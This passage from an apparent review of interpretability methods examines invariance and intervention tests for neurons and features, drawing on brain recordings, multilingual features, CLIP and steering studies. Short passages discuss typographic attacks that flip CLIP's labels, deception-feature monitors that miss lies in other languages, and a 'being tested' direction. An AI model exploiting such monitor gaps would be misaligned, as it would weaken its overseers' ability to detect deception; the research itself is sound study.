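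Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 units, where a unit is one neuron or a few neighbours that the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average to only 2.8% of the pictures. One unit responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but not to other faces, so its AUC for separating those photographs from the rest was 1. The researchers repeated the calculation for 99 random sets of seven pictures to test how easily such a score could arise by chance. They called a unit invariant only if its AUC was higher than the AUCs for all 99 random sets. By this standard, 51 of the 132 units were invariant, with a median AUC of 0.94.

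Photographs of one person share a face shape and often a hairstyle, so a unit that responds to all of them could still be relying on visual cues. Another unit passed harder tests. It responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and to the written words "Halle Berry". It did not respond to pictures of Catwoman that did not show her, which are good look-alikes because they keep the costume and remove the person.

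In a third recording, one unit responded to photographs of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Opera House. The two buildings presumably looked alike to the patient, so the photographs alone could not show whether the unit was responding to a shape or an identity. But the unit also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" and not to "Eiffel Tower", and the buildings' similar shape cannot explain its response to a written name.

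Responses to names were rare. The researchers tested names in 18 of 21 sessions, and eight of the 132 responsive units responded to an individual and that individual's name but to no other name. Researchers later called neurons like these "concept cells", but Quian Quiroga and colleagues cautioned that each neuron probably responds to several things. Eight of their 51 invariant units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. They also pointed out that a half-hour session covers a tiny part of what a patient knows, so if each neuron responded to only one thing, the chance of finding that thing among some 90 pictures would be very small.

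### "17" and "seventeen"

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on neurons in language models that seem to respond to numbers. They gave each model the sentence "The number is *n*" for every number from 1 to 40 and recorded each neuron's activation to get its tuning curve. Some neurons have a bell-shaped curve that peaks at a middle value, such as 18. Such a neuron might track the size of the number, or it might only respond to a few digit tokens. Wu and colleagues therefore used digits alone to select neurons with bell-shaped curves, then repeated the test with number words and correlated each neuron's two curves.

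In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, the average correlation was between 0.59 and 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for randomly chosen neurons in the same models. One likely reason the random neurons correlate is that other properties change with *n* in both formats. Small numbers, for example, are more common in text than large ones and shorter to write. A neuron that responds to common words would respond less as *n* grows in both formats, so its two curves would correlate even if it didn't represent quantity. Only the margin over random neurons is evidence of anything beyond these shared properties, and it was large in the Phi models but modest in Ministral-8B.

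Wu and colleagues report that 73% to 83% of the bell-shaped neurons in these families had correlations above 0.5, a cutoff they call arbitrary. But in a model whose random neurons have an average correlation of 0.51, about half of those random neurons would probably pass it too.

They conclude that the neurons are "partly format-invariant", meaning that a neuron's response depends on the number in both formats but also on the format itself. At a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, the digit curve accounts for only about 35% to 50% of the variation in the word curve. A correlation also compares only the shapes of the curves. A neuron that responded ten times as strongly to "17" as to "seventeen" could have a correlation of 1, although it would be far from invariant by the definition used here.

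To get an upper reference point as well as a lower one, a researcher could put the digits in a second sentence, such as "There were 17 of them", and correlate the two digit curves. If they correlated at only 0.75, 0.70 across formats would be about as high as anyone could expect. If they correlated at 0.98, changing the format would clearly have lowered the correlation a lot.

The result also varies between model families. In seven Qwen models the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.64, and in most it was below 0.55. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.96, so nearly complete invariance to this change is possible, but a single neuron is weak evidence about the typical one.

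### Features that respond in several languages

In 2024, Anthropic described an SAE feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, among other languages. To find out how common such features are, researchers have since measured how many features respond to both a text and its translation.

The usual measure of overlap between two texts is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on either. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) computed it for the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, with unrelated paragraphs in the same language pairs as a baseline. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers and low at both ends of the model, where the network deals with particular tokens. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially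 between languages with different scripts. On one task, completing "the opposite of small is" in three languages, 20 of the 27 features they had labelled multilingual were active in all three. They had chosen the 27 partly for responding in many languages, so this result can't be used to estimate how common such features are.

Counting every feature that is active anywhere in a paragraph, like taking the maximum over tokens, lets stray activations add up in longer texts. This could explain why Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the overlap between translations rose with length. They then compared single sentences from the beginnings and ends of paired English and French paragraphs. Final sentences overlapped more than first ones when the paragraphs were translations, and less when they were unrelated. Stray activations should have affected first and final sentences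 equally, so they think the model represents the meaning more fully as it processes more of the text. They present this result as preliminary.

#### Changing one thing at a time

Serbian is useful for separating these changes because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert one into the other without loss. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) reports that across five Gemma models, the same sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap for the same sentence rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while the overlap for unrelated sentences fell by half.

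That study used 30 sentences. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 and changed their script, wording and language separately. It recorded Gemma-3-27B's features at the last token of each sentence, where 10 to 20 are typically active. The last column converts the overlaps into numbers of features, assuming 15 are active per sentence.

| What differs | Average overlap | Shared features out of 15 |
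|---|---|---|
| Script (Serbian in two alphabets) | 0.73 | 13 |
| Wording (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 | 12 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 | 10 |
| All three (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 | 8 |
| All three, and the meaning too | 0.13 | 3 |

Changing the script, which replaces every letter, affected the features less than rewording did. A new script keeps the same words in the same order, whereas a paraphrase can slightly shift the emphasis or meaning. The number of cues a change removes therefore poorly predicts how much a model's activity will change.

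The fall from 0.39 to 0.13 when the meaning changes is good evidence that many features respond to content, but part of it may come from dates, prices and names. The sentences come from news, children's articles and travel guides, which contain many of these. A translation keeps them, but an unrelated sentence has different ones. A harder test would compare each sentence with a different statement about the same people and numbers. Serbian and Russian also share related words, such as вода for "water", so comparing them only partly changes the surface form.

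#### Results that point the other way

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They looked for neurons and SAE features that respond mainly to one language, first in its normal script and then in Latin letters. For Hindi and other languages with their own scripts, the two searches found largely different units, with an overlap usually below 0.3. By contrast, shuffling the words of each sentence left an overlap above 0.7 in many of these languages.

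The two sets of results are compatible. Karne compared all the features active on a sentence, including those for its topic. Verma and colleagues selected units because they distinguish one language from others, and script is an excellent cue for that. Karne also suggests that models rarely see romanised text of this kind, whereas Serbian is common in both alphabets. So the Hindi result shows that "Hindi" is the wrong label for many of the units Verma and colleagues selected, and that "Hindi in its usual script" would be better, but it does not show that a model's features for rivers or lying depend on script.

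Results also differ greatly between models. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had five small models solve school mathematics problems in six languages. They trained SAEs on the written solutions and measured what fraction of 128 active features two languages shared.

| Model | Features shared between languages | Problems solved in all six languages |
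|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87% to 96% | 137 |
| Qwen3 (two sizes) | 11% to 15% in early layers tested, 50% to 62% in late ones | 151 and 202 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1% to 17% | 63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% to 6% | 60 |

Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more than size. The amount of training data for the SAEs may also matter. It varied between models because they used only problems that a model had solved in every language. By their totals, the Llama and Phi SAEs had about 46,000 and 59,000 activation vectors per layer, compared with at least 122,000 for the others. An SAE with little data may learn separate features for things that the model itself represents together. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma had less data than Qwen but shared more features. Gemma's high figure also needs care because all the texts are solutions to school mathematics problems, so two solutions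 to *different* problems might share many features too.

For single concepts, sharing seems more limited. *A Universal Vibe* (2026) lists the 100 features most associated with slang in each of English, Hebrew and Russian. At one layer, nine features appeared on all three lists, 32 on two and 209 on only one. Nine is far more than chance would produce, but a researcher who picked a feature from the English list would probably get one missing from the other two. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) also reports that some toxicity features are common to several languages, particularly in the middle layers, while others are specific to certain languages.

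A feature shared across languages may also detect something that translation doesn't change, such as punctuation. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a study of how models learn grammatical agreement, found that most of the features Hindi shared with other languages detected punctuation or parentheses. Weak activations can also be misleading. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that many features in the earliest layers respond mostly to a single token but occasionally to unrelated ones. These features look more multilingual when all their activations are counted than when only the 100 strongest are.

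#### Labels that fail in some languages

Karne's larger study also tested individual labels. It selected features that had labels about content and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then checked whether they were active on the same sentence in Serbian. They failed to activate on the Serbian versions up to four times as often as on English paraphrases. This ratio is probably too high, as Karne acknowledges, because an English paraphrase is close to one of the texts used to select the features. Comparing the two Serbian scripts is fairer because neither was used in the selection. Features failed to activate on Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as on Latin, although the sentences were identical apart from the alphabet.

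The labels don't show this. A monitor built on a feature labelled "deception" could work well in English but miss more lies in Serbian, and its developers would find out only by testing it in Serbian.

### Pictures, and words inside pictures

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with their captions, using one network for images and another for text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the image network and found neurons that resemble the concept cells. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". An older image network had a neuron that responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

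CLIP's response to written words could override its response to the rest of a picture. Goh and colleagues printed a word eight times across each photograph and counted how often a simple classifier that used CLIP's neurons changed its answer to the target object. They tested each word on 1,000 photographs, and the letters changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels.

| Printed text | Intended wrong answer | Success rate |
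|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

In another example, the model classified an image of a chihuahua with "pizza" printed over it as a pizza, with a probability of 83.7%. OpenAI traces the piggy-bank error to a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs.

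A neuron that responds to both a pizza and the word "pizza" passes a test of invariance, but its activity shouldn't be taken as evidence that the picture shows a pizza. Goh and colleagues compare these neurons to topic features, and the label "about pizza" fits both the food and the word. Similarly, a text feature that responds to lies in ten languages may also respond to a dictionary entry for "lie" in all ten.

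A neuron that responds to both pictures and words may still link its topics through spelling. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. It may respond to photographs of Philadelphia, but the only obvious thing its topics share is their first four letters. The researchers suggest that such a neuron might start with a superficial overlap and then extend to everything connected with each word.

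Images of text can also produce similar activations just because the text is displayed in the same style. Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's activations for images of single words, all in black letters on white. The similarity for one pair of related words was about 0.98, but it fell to about 0.52 after they subtracted the average activation over images of 10,000 words. Much of the original similarity came from the black letters and white background.

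Captions cause a related problem in brain imaging. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, used scans of 17 people who saw 180 concepts as sentences, as clouds of related words and as pictures. For each voxel, they correlated the responses to the 180 concepts between each pair of formats and averaged the three correlations. Voxels with reliably high scores clustered in three regions of the left hemisphere, and the researchers conclude that these regions represent concepts whatever the format. But the concept's name appeared beside every picture and in bold in the sentences and word clouds, so a voxel that responded to the look or length of the printed word could also score well. Showing the pictures without names would remove this explanation.

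*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) provides stronger evidence in one respect. Many of the features it reports in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to images, although the sparse autoencoder (SAE) was trained only on text. The SAE could not have learned to associate a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge with the bridge's name, so the model itself must already have represented the two in similar ways.

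### Invariant but too broad

A feature that is active on anything to do with San Francisco would respond to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in any language and to photographs of it, so invariance tests alone would not show that "Golden Gate Bridge" is too narrow a label. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* similarly objects that the Golden Gate Bridge feature gets its label from the texts that activate it most strongly, although most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge.

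A neuron's label may fit only its strongest responses, as with GPT-2's sentiment direction. Goh and colleagues sorted about 650 images by how strongly each activated a neuron for Donald Trump. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also responded to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

Invariance tests need examples of a similar concept in every form. For a feature that seems to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, these could be an English sentence, a Greek sentence and a photograph, all of the Brooklyn Bridge. Suppose the feature averages 10 on English texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, 6 on Greek texts and 5 on photographs, but no more than 2 on the Brooklyn Bridge in any form. Its response depends considerably on form, but a threshold of 3 would separate the two bridges in all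 three. Suppose a second feature averages 9 on both bridges in every form. It is perfectly invariant to form but doesn't distinguish the bridges, so its label should be "bridges" or something broader.

Look-alikes need to be tested in other languages as well as English, because a feature can be precise in the language that dominates its training data and vague elsewhere. For example, it might separate the two bridges in English but respond to any bridge in Greek.

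### Checking that the meaning survived

The opposite error is to reject a good component because the new text no longer contains the concept. Suppose a share *q* of the paraphrases keep the concept, and a component responds to a share *r* of texts that have the concept and a share *f* of texts that lack it. It will then respond to

*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*

of the paraphrases. With *q* = 0.8, *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, this is 73%. A component that recognises 90% of real cases would seem to miss more than a quarter of them, mostly because of the paraphrases.

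Karne's larger study shows how often this might happen. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Russian and Serbian. LaBSE, a separate model that turns sentences in many languages into vectors, then filtered out versions too unlike the original. Two native speakers of each language judged whether the remaining paraphrases kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases, 90.7% of the Russian and 70.7% of the Serbian. Nearly three in ten of the Serbian paraphrases that passed the automatic check therefore still needed correcting.

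Most corrections changed only one to three words, and some concerned style instead of meaning, so the share of paraphrases that lost the original meaning must be smaller than the share that was corrected. Karne also found no robust difference in the main results between accepted and corrected paraphrases. But that study measured the overlap between whole sets of features, which a small change in meaning may barely affect. A test of a single feature for doubt or deception could depend on the very word that was wrong.

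Judges also need to check whether a paraphrase preserves the concept being tested, not just the overall meaning. "17 times 6 is 92. No, too small: it is 102" and "17 times 6 is 102, not 92" state the same facts, so someone comparing their overall meaning might well accept the second as a paraphrase. But only the first shows a person noticing and fixing an error, so a feature for self-correction *should* respond less to the second. Some of the paraphrases that Ma and colleagues used to reject reasoning features had this flaw.

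Blind ratings of each text on its own, like those suggested earlier for reasoning, avoid this problem because raters judge only whether the concept is present. Raters will disagree about some texts, as the two Serbian speakers did more often than the English ones, and the researcher can set those texts aside. The texts have to be rated and excluded before anyone looks at the activations, because a researcher who knows which paraphrases the component missed will be strongly tempted to find fault with just those.

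## Intervening on the component

Changing the input shows what a component responds to, but not whether the model uses the information the component carries. Steering with the component or ablating it can show whether the model uses that information, but even a large effect doesn't prove that the component's label is correct, as the "wait" detector illustrated.

### Steering towards "wait"

*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* steers a DeepSeek reasoning model with 100 features selected for their effect on "wait" tokens. Strengthening many of the features that raise the score of "wait" quickly produced "WaitWait…", and reversing them made the word disappear. The researchers' best guess is that these features only help produce the word. Other features seemed to change the reasoning itself, for example by making the model return to its first approach.

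The researchers then steered the model with four features during the first 100 tokens of each of 100 mathematics solutions. Without steering, the model had solved 81 of the problems.

| Feature | Effect on the score of "wait" | Problems solved | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31748 | Raises it | 61 | +45% |
| 188 | Lowers it | 84 | +28% |
| 744 | Lowers it | 81 | +39% |
| 25929 | Lowers it | 79 | +21% |

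All four features made the solutions longer, including the three that lower "wait", so longer reasoning is poor evidence for any particular label. The researchers did not report steering with random directions of the same strength, so some of the extra length may come from disturbing the model.

If a feature makes the model more likely to write "wait", the word itself could also lengthen the reasoning. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses of "wait" that come before a jump in the model's probability for its answer from those that come after. Before the jump, the word usually extends or revises the reasoning, and afterwards it usually introduces a check, so more reasoning follows in both cases.

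### Predictions that differ

Suppose a researcher has labelled a component "reconsidering a step". These interventions could show whether it only promotes "wait".

| Intervention | If it promotes "wait" | If it represents reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen it | More "wait" | More "wait", "that can't be right" and "let me redo this" |
| Strengthen it and block "wait" tokens | Little effect | The model still goes back over its steps |
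| Strengthen it while the model reasons in Finnish | Stray English words, or nothing | More reconsidering, in Finnish |
| Remove it after a planted error | Fewer corrections that start with "wait" | Fewer corrections in any wording |

Blocking the word also gives a number. Let E be the effect of steering on some behaviour, and E_blocked the effect when the model can't write "wait" in either the steered or the unsteered runs. The share of the effect that depends on the word is

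1 − E_blocked / E.

If steering raises the share of planted errors that the model fixes from 30% to 50%, but only from 28% to 32% when the word is blocked, 80% of the effect depends on the word. The model may switch to "hmm" if the list of blocked tokens leaves it out, but a list that covers every way of expressing doubt also blocks the concept.

The most useful predictions are about later choices that involve few words related to the label. Steering with a Paris direction should make the model more likely to name the Seine when asked which river runs through the city in its story. Steering with a direction for "being tested" should change what the model does with a password it finds, not just how often it mentions tests.

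### Present, used, and in what role

Information can be present in a system without being used. Hu and colleagues give the example that researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many visual areas of the brain, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. They also distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. Removing a component can show that the output depends on it, but several accounts of what the component does may predict the same change. They recommend stating the operation that the component supposedly performs, then predicting where and when an effect should appear and which later quantities should or should not change.

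Electrical stimulation of the brain's face areas is a good precedent. *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception* (Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues, 2012) describes a patient with electrodes over two face-selective patches in the right hemisphere. When the researchers applied current, the patient said that the faces of people in the room looked "metamorphosed". Objects looked normal, and so did faces when the researchers only pretended to stimulate or stimulated nearby sites that were not face-selective. Stimulating an area that detected only curves should have distorted round objects too, so the result favours face selectivity over the curvature explanation discussed earlier.

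These controls also apply to language models. A researcher can run the intervention at zero strength to catch errors in the code, intervene on equally active components with other labels, and measure outputs unrelated to the concept.

In *Facephenes and rainbows*, Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) report an effect closer to steering. When they stimulated the face area of another patient's brain, he saw an illusory face on whatever object he was viewing, but the object itself looked the same. Earlier work had decoded information about other categories from such areas. Since stimulation left the patient's perception of objects intact, Schalk and colleagues warn against assuming that decodable information affects behaviour. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one patient.

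Selectivity also did not reliably predict a site's causal role. In *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus* (2014), Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues stimulated the fusiform gyrus in ten patients, five on each side. They found 13 face-selective sites on the right and 12 on the left, with some strongly selective sites on both sides. Stimulation on the right changed how faces looked to all five patients, whereas stimulation on the left never did and instead produced effects such as sparkles or moving balls of light. A researcher with only the recordings would have labelled both sides "face area". *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* similarly found that stimulation caused distortions at some face-selective sites but not all.

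Even a specific effect may arise away from the site of the intervention. In a patient described in *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity*, stimulating any of four face-selective regions reduced face selectivity in distant ones, including some in the other hemisphere. Steering likewise changes the input to every later layer, so a direction may work at a layer other than the one where the model computes the concept.

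### An audit of steering in 17 models

Wu and colleagues tested how well steering results hold up under stricter controls. They used 24 concepts in 12 pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo or freedom and justice. To build each direction, they averaged the activations on roughly three to eight Chinese and English sentences about the concept and subtracted the average on neutral sentences. Some sentences named the concept, while others only described it ("the city where the Eiffel Tower stands"). They then steered the model on six neutral prompts and measured

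effect = change in [log p(target words) − log p(control words)].

For Paris, the target words were "Paris", "France", "Eiffel" and "French", and the control words belonged to Tokyo. The audit had four safeguards.

- Strength depended on the size of the model's own activations: h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂, where d̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. At c = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the activation.
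- Steering with the control concept's direction had to reverse the effect.
- Random directions had to fail to produce it.
- Wu and colleagues chose the layer and strength on some concepts and scored them on others.

Under these conditions the average effect was positive in all 17 models. Concrete concepts were easier to steer than abstract ones. In Qwen3-8B, the average effect was 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstractions, so steering may also have a smaller effect on an abstract concept like deception.

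#### Does steering work better in larger models?

With the corrected procedure, the effect showed no significant trend with model size. The estimated increase was 0.31 per doubling, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73. A less careful procedure, which used a fixed layer, a fixed raw strength and the probability of the target's first token as the score, had shown the effect growing steadily from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B. But a fixed raw strength changes the activations by a different proportion in each model, because the raw direction's length varied from 12% to 27% of the activation's.

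Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting any one of the units, the score, or the choice of layer and strength is enough to remove the apparent rise. Their breakdown clearly supports this only for the score. They tested two kinds of unit with two ways of choosing the layer and strength, and found no significant trend in any of the four combinations, but all four used the corrected score.

The absence of a trend is also weaker evidence than the interval suggests. From the smallest model to the largest, the average effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. An ordinary regression that treats each model as one data point gives an interval of about −3.7 to 4.3 per doubling, so a large trend in either direction is still possible. The evidence for a rise doesn't survive the audit, but five models are too few to show that size makes no difference.

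#### Concepts or their words?

None of the four safeguards separates a concept from its vocabulary. A direction that only promoted the token "Paris" would make the target words more likely, the equivalent direction for "Tokyo" would reverse the effect, and random directions would do neither. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that steering with the names left out, and scores that don't depend on particular words, would make the test more valid. It would also help to compare the Paris direction with one built only to make the concept's name more likely, applied at the same strength. If the Paris direction raised the probability of "Seine" no more than the name-only direction did, there would be little reason to think it represents more than the name.

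The sample texts contain a little evidence of broader effects. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for a short everyday story, it wrote about a woman looking out at her garden over coffee. With the dolphin direction added, she looked out at ocean waves in a coastal town, and the passage didn't mention dolphins. This direction evidently affects more than the word "dolphin", though its effect could be described equally well as "the sea".

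#### Too much steering

With the Paris direction at strength c = 0.2, the same story included a Parisian street and a view of the Eiffel Tower. At c = 0.35, the output was "Parisian Parisian Parisian". The measured effect, averaged over concepts, also rose with strength, peaked and then fell.

A score based on target words may miss the collapse, because a model that can only repeat "Paris" also gives "Paris" a high probability. In models with 24 billion parameters or more, Wu and colleagues tried only strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, all above the level at which this example broke down. The safe range depends on the concept, layer and model, so these effects may still be sound, but fluent samples at the chosen strength would be evidence for that. In the "wait" experiment, the added vector was 1.5 times as long as the activation, so general damage could plausibly explain the fall from 81 to 61 correct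 answers.

A harmful side effect of steering is weak evidence about whether a component's label is correct. One example is the drop in accuracy when Ma and colleagues steered with supposed reasoning features. Researchers should lower the steering strength until unrelated text is about as fluent as it was without steering, then check whether the specific effect remains. Steering with random directions of the same length shows how much harm comes from the size of the intervention alone.

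#### Clamping one neuron

Wu and colleagues also tried fixing the most selective neuron for a concept at a chosen value. This degraded the output without bringing out the concept, although a direction spread over many neurons did steer the output towards it. The neuron may carry information that the model doesn't use, or it may be one of many that the model uses together. The result is therefore evidence that the neuron doesn't control the concept on its own, but little evidence that it plays no part in representing it.

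### Removing features that detect one token

Cho and colleagues ablated single-token features, which are known surface-form detectors, and measured the change in the score of each feature's token wherever the feature was active. They also ablated other features with similar average activations for comparison. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, ablating the single-token features lowered the token's score significantly more than ablating the comparison features in 178 of 208 layers.

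A feature can therefore pass a well-controlled causal test while representing only a word. The comparison features ruled out general damage, and the result held in thousands of features, but the test measured only whether each feature matters for its token. The equivalent test for a supposed deception feature would measure whether removing it lowers the score of "lie", which could happen whether the feature represents deception or only detects the word.

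The effects were also small. Removing a feature for a number or digit lowered the token's score by 0.52 on average, which cuts its odds against any unaffected token by about 41%. For ordinary nouns, the drop was 0.063, or about 6%. With thousands of features, differences this small easily reach statistical significance.

Where a researcher measures the effect also matters. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, removing late-layer features usually did far more direct damage to the token's final score than removing early-layer features, but the early removals disrupted later layers 4 to 16 times as much. Someone who checked only the final score could wrongly conclude that the early features hardly matter.

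### When nothing happens

Removing a component may have no effect because the model doesn't use it, or because another component has the same effect. Suppose a later layer reacts once the total signal for deception reaches 1, and two components each supply 1.2. Removing either one still leaves enough signal, so the layer stops reacting only when both are removed. Experiments that remove one component at a time would find no effect on the reaction, although the model uses both.

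Other parts of the network can also adjust after the intervention. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs. They compare this with research on zebra finches, in which temporarily silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits that depend on the region, making the region look more essential than it is. An intervention can therefore overstate a component's importance as well as understate it.

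Cho and colleagues measured redundancy by checking whether a token's rank stayed within twice its original value after they removed its feature. It did for 96% to 98% of features in two Llama-based models with LlamaScope SAEs, and for 62% to 71% in the two Gemma-2 models. They describe the token as returning to its earlier rank, but they measured the rank in the same layer as the removal, where no later component could have compensated. The rank barely moved in the first place, either because other features in that layer carried the same information or because the removed feature contributed little. These full-depth tests used LlamaScope only on Llama-based models and the other SAEs only on Gemma models, so the difference could come from the models rather than the SAEs.

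A researcher can tell an unused component from a redundant one by removing a group of correlated components together, then probing each later layer for the concept, such as deception. If a probe still detects the concept just after the removal, the model had another source for it. If the signal vanishes and then reappears three layers later, the model rebuilt it. If it never reappears and the behaviour doesn't change, the model probably doesn't need that information for this task.

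### Hallucination neurons

Cavus and colleagues designed a five-step protocol for testing claims that a few neurons detect and control a behaviour, and applied it to neurons said to cause made-up answers.

1. Check whether neurons outside the selected set carry nearly the same signal.
2. Repeat the selection on resampled data.
3. Repeat it with a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons.
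4. Suppress the selected neurons, and compare the result with random neurons from the same layers.
5. Repeat the selection on other datasets and models.

In the first three steps, covered in the earlier discussion of selection, most of the neurons were replaceable. For the intervention, Cavus and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by 0 or 2 and asked 500 questions, with five random seeds.

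| Condition | Gemma 3 4B, trivia (9 neurons) | MedGemma 4B, biomedical questions (7 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49.6% correct | 48.6% correct |
| Selected neurons suppressed | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

The results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that suppression has a significant effect that random neurons don't reproduce. On trivia, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of about five questions in 500. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy twice as much as suppressing the selected ones, though it raised accuracy. The reported p values compare suppression with no intervention, so they don't test whether suppressing the selected neurons has a different effect from suppressing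 random ones.

The direction of the effect also casts doubt on the label. If the neurons cause made-up answers, suppressing and doubling them should have opposite effects, but both lowered accuracy in both models, which looks more like general disturbance. However, accuracy is a crude measure here because it counts a refusal as a wrong answer, and a model that made up fewer answers might refuse more often. Cavus and colleagues say they did not test the models' general abilities, so they can't exclude general damage.

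In the last step, the trivia and biomedical datasets shared four selected neurons, but no neuron was selected for all three datasets. The probe trained on trivia still reached an AUC of 0.868 on the biomedical questions. Information about made-up answers is present in a form that transfers between subjects, but neither the selection nor the intervention shows that these particular neurons encode it.

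### Units chosen with a localizer

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the units found by the localizer method, which comes from brain imaging, matter for the task. It covers 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. One localizer compares ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. The other compares 100 sums of numbers from 100 to 200 with 100 sums of numbers from 1 to 20.

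They ranked the units in each layer's output by how strongly each unit favoured the first set, then zeroed the top 1% and tested the models on multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with the bottom 1% and with 15 random selections.

Removing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than the controls did on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, removing the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the top ones. Removing units selected by the arithmetic localizer also lowered accuracy on all three false-belief benchmarks more than removing units selected by the false-belief localizer. The labels "belief unit" and "arithmetic unit" therefore do not fit these units.

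The localizers may explain part of this failure. Hard sums used three-digit numbers and easy sums used one- or two-digit numbers, so the top units could just be detecting longer numbers. The belief localizer had only ten stories on each side, few enough that many units could rank highly by chance.

The result for the bottom units is less surprising than the paper suggests. The paper calls them the least active units, but they are the units with the lowest t values, and a strongly negative t value means a strong preference for the other set. In the arithmetic localizer, the bottom units are those that favour easy sums, and these units may well matter for mathematics. Units with t values near zero would have been a better control.

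### Swapping activations

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain another problem with setting a unit to zero in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* If the unit's activation is normally far from zero, later layers receive a value they have rarely or never received before, so a drop in performance may reflect the unusual value rather than the lost information. Replacing the activation with its average over many texts is less disruptive, but the average may also be a value that never occurs. Activation patching, which Chauhan and colleagues used on full stops, avoids the problem by copying in an activation from another text.

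Patching also allows a crossed design. Suppose the model has just written "17 times 6 is 92." A researcher copies in the component's activation from each of four other texts in turn and counts how often the model then corrects the error.

| Source of the activation | If the component signals "wait" | If it signals that a step needs correcting |
|---|---|---|
| "8 times 7 is 54. Wait," | More corrections | More corrections |
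| "8 times 7 is 54. No, too small:" | No change | More corrections |
| "Wait" in "Wait for the green light" | More corrections | No change |
| "The ferry leaves at nine." | No change | No change |

The researcher reads the first two activations at the final punctuation mark. A "wait" detector may activate only on the word itself, so the test is worth repeating with the activation from "Wait" in the first text.

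This test also needs a positive control. Copying the whole residual stream from the same position, instead of just one component's share, should increase corrections when the source is "No, too small:". If it doesn't, the model may carry the information at another position or layer, and a failed transfer with a single component would be only weak evidence against that component. If the whole stream raises corrections by 30 points and the component alone raises them by 3, the component may carry some of the signal, but most of it lies elsewhere.

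## When a concept is made up of surface cues

Most of the tests so far vary a concept and its surface cues separately, but some concepts don't allow this. If a researcher cuts "Would you mind opening the window, please?" down to "Open the window", the request is no longer polite. The removed words are constitutive cues, meaning they make the request polite rather than just accompany politeness, so a politeness feature should stop responding without them.

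A more general objection is that a language model receives only tokens, so it must derive whatever it represents about deception or reasoning from surface form. A concept representation might then be just a rich combination of cues, and a researcher could make any component fail by removing enough cues.

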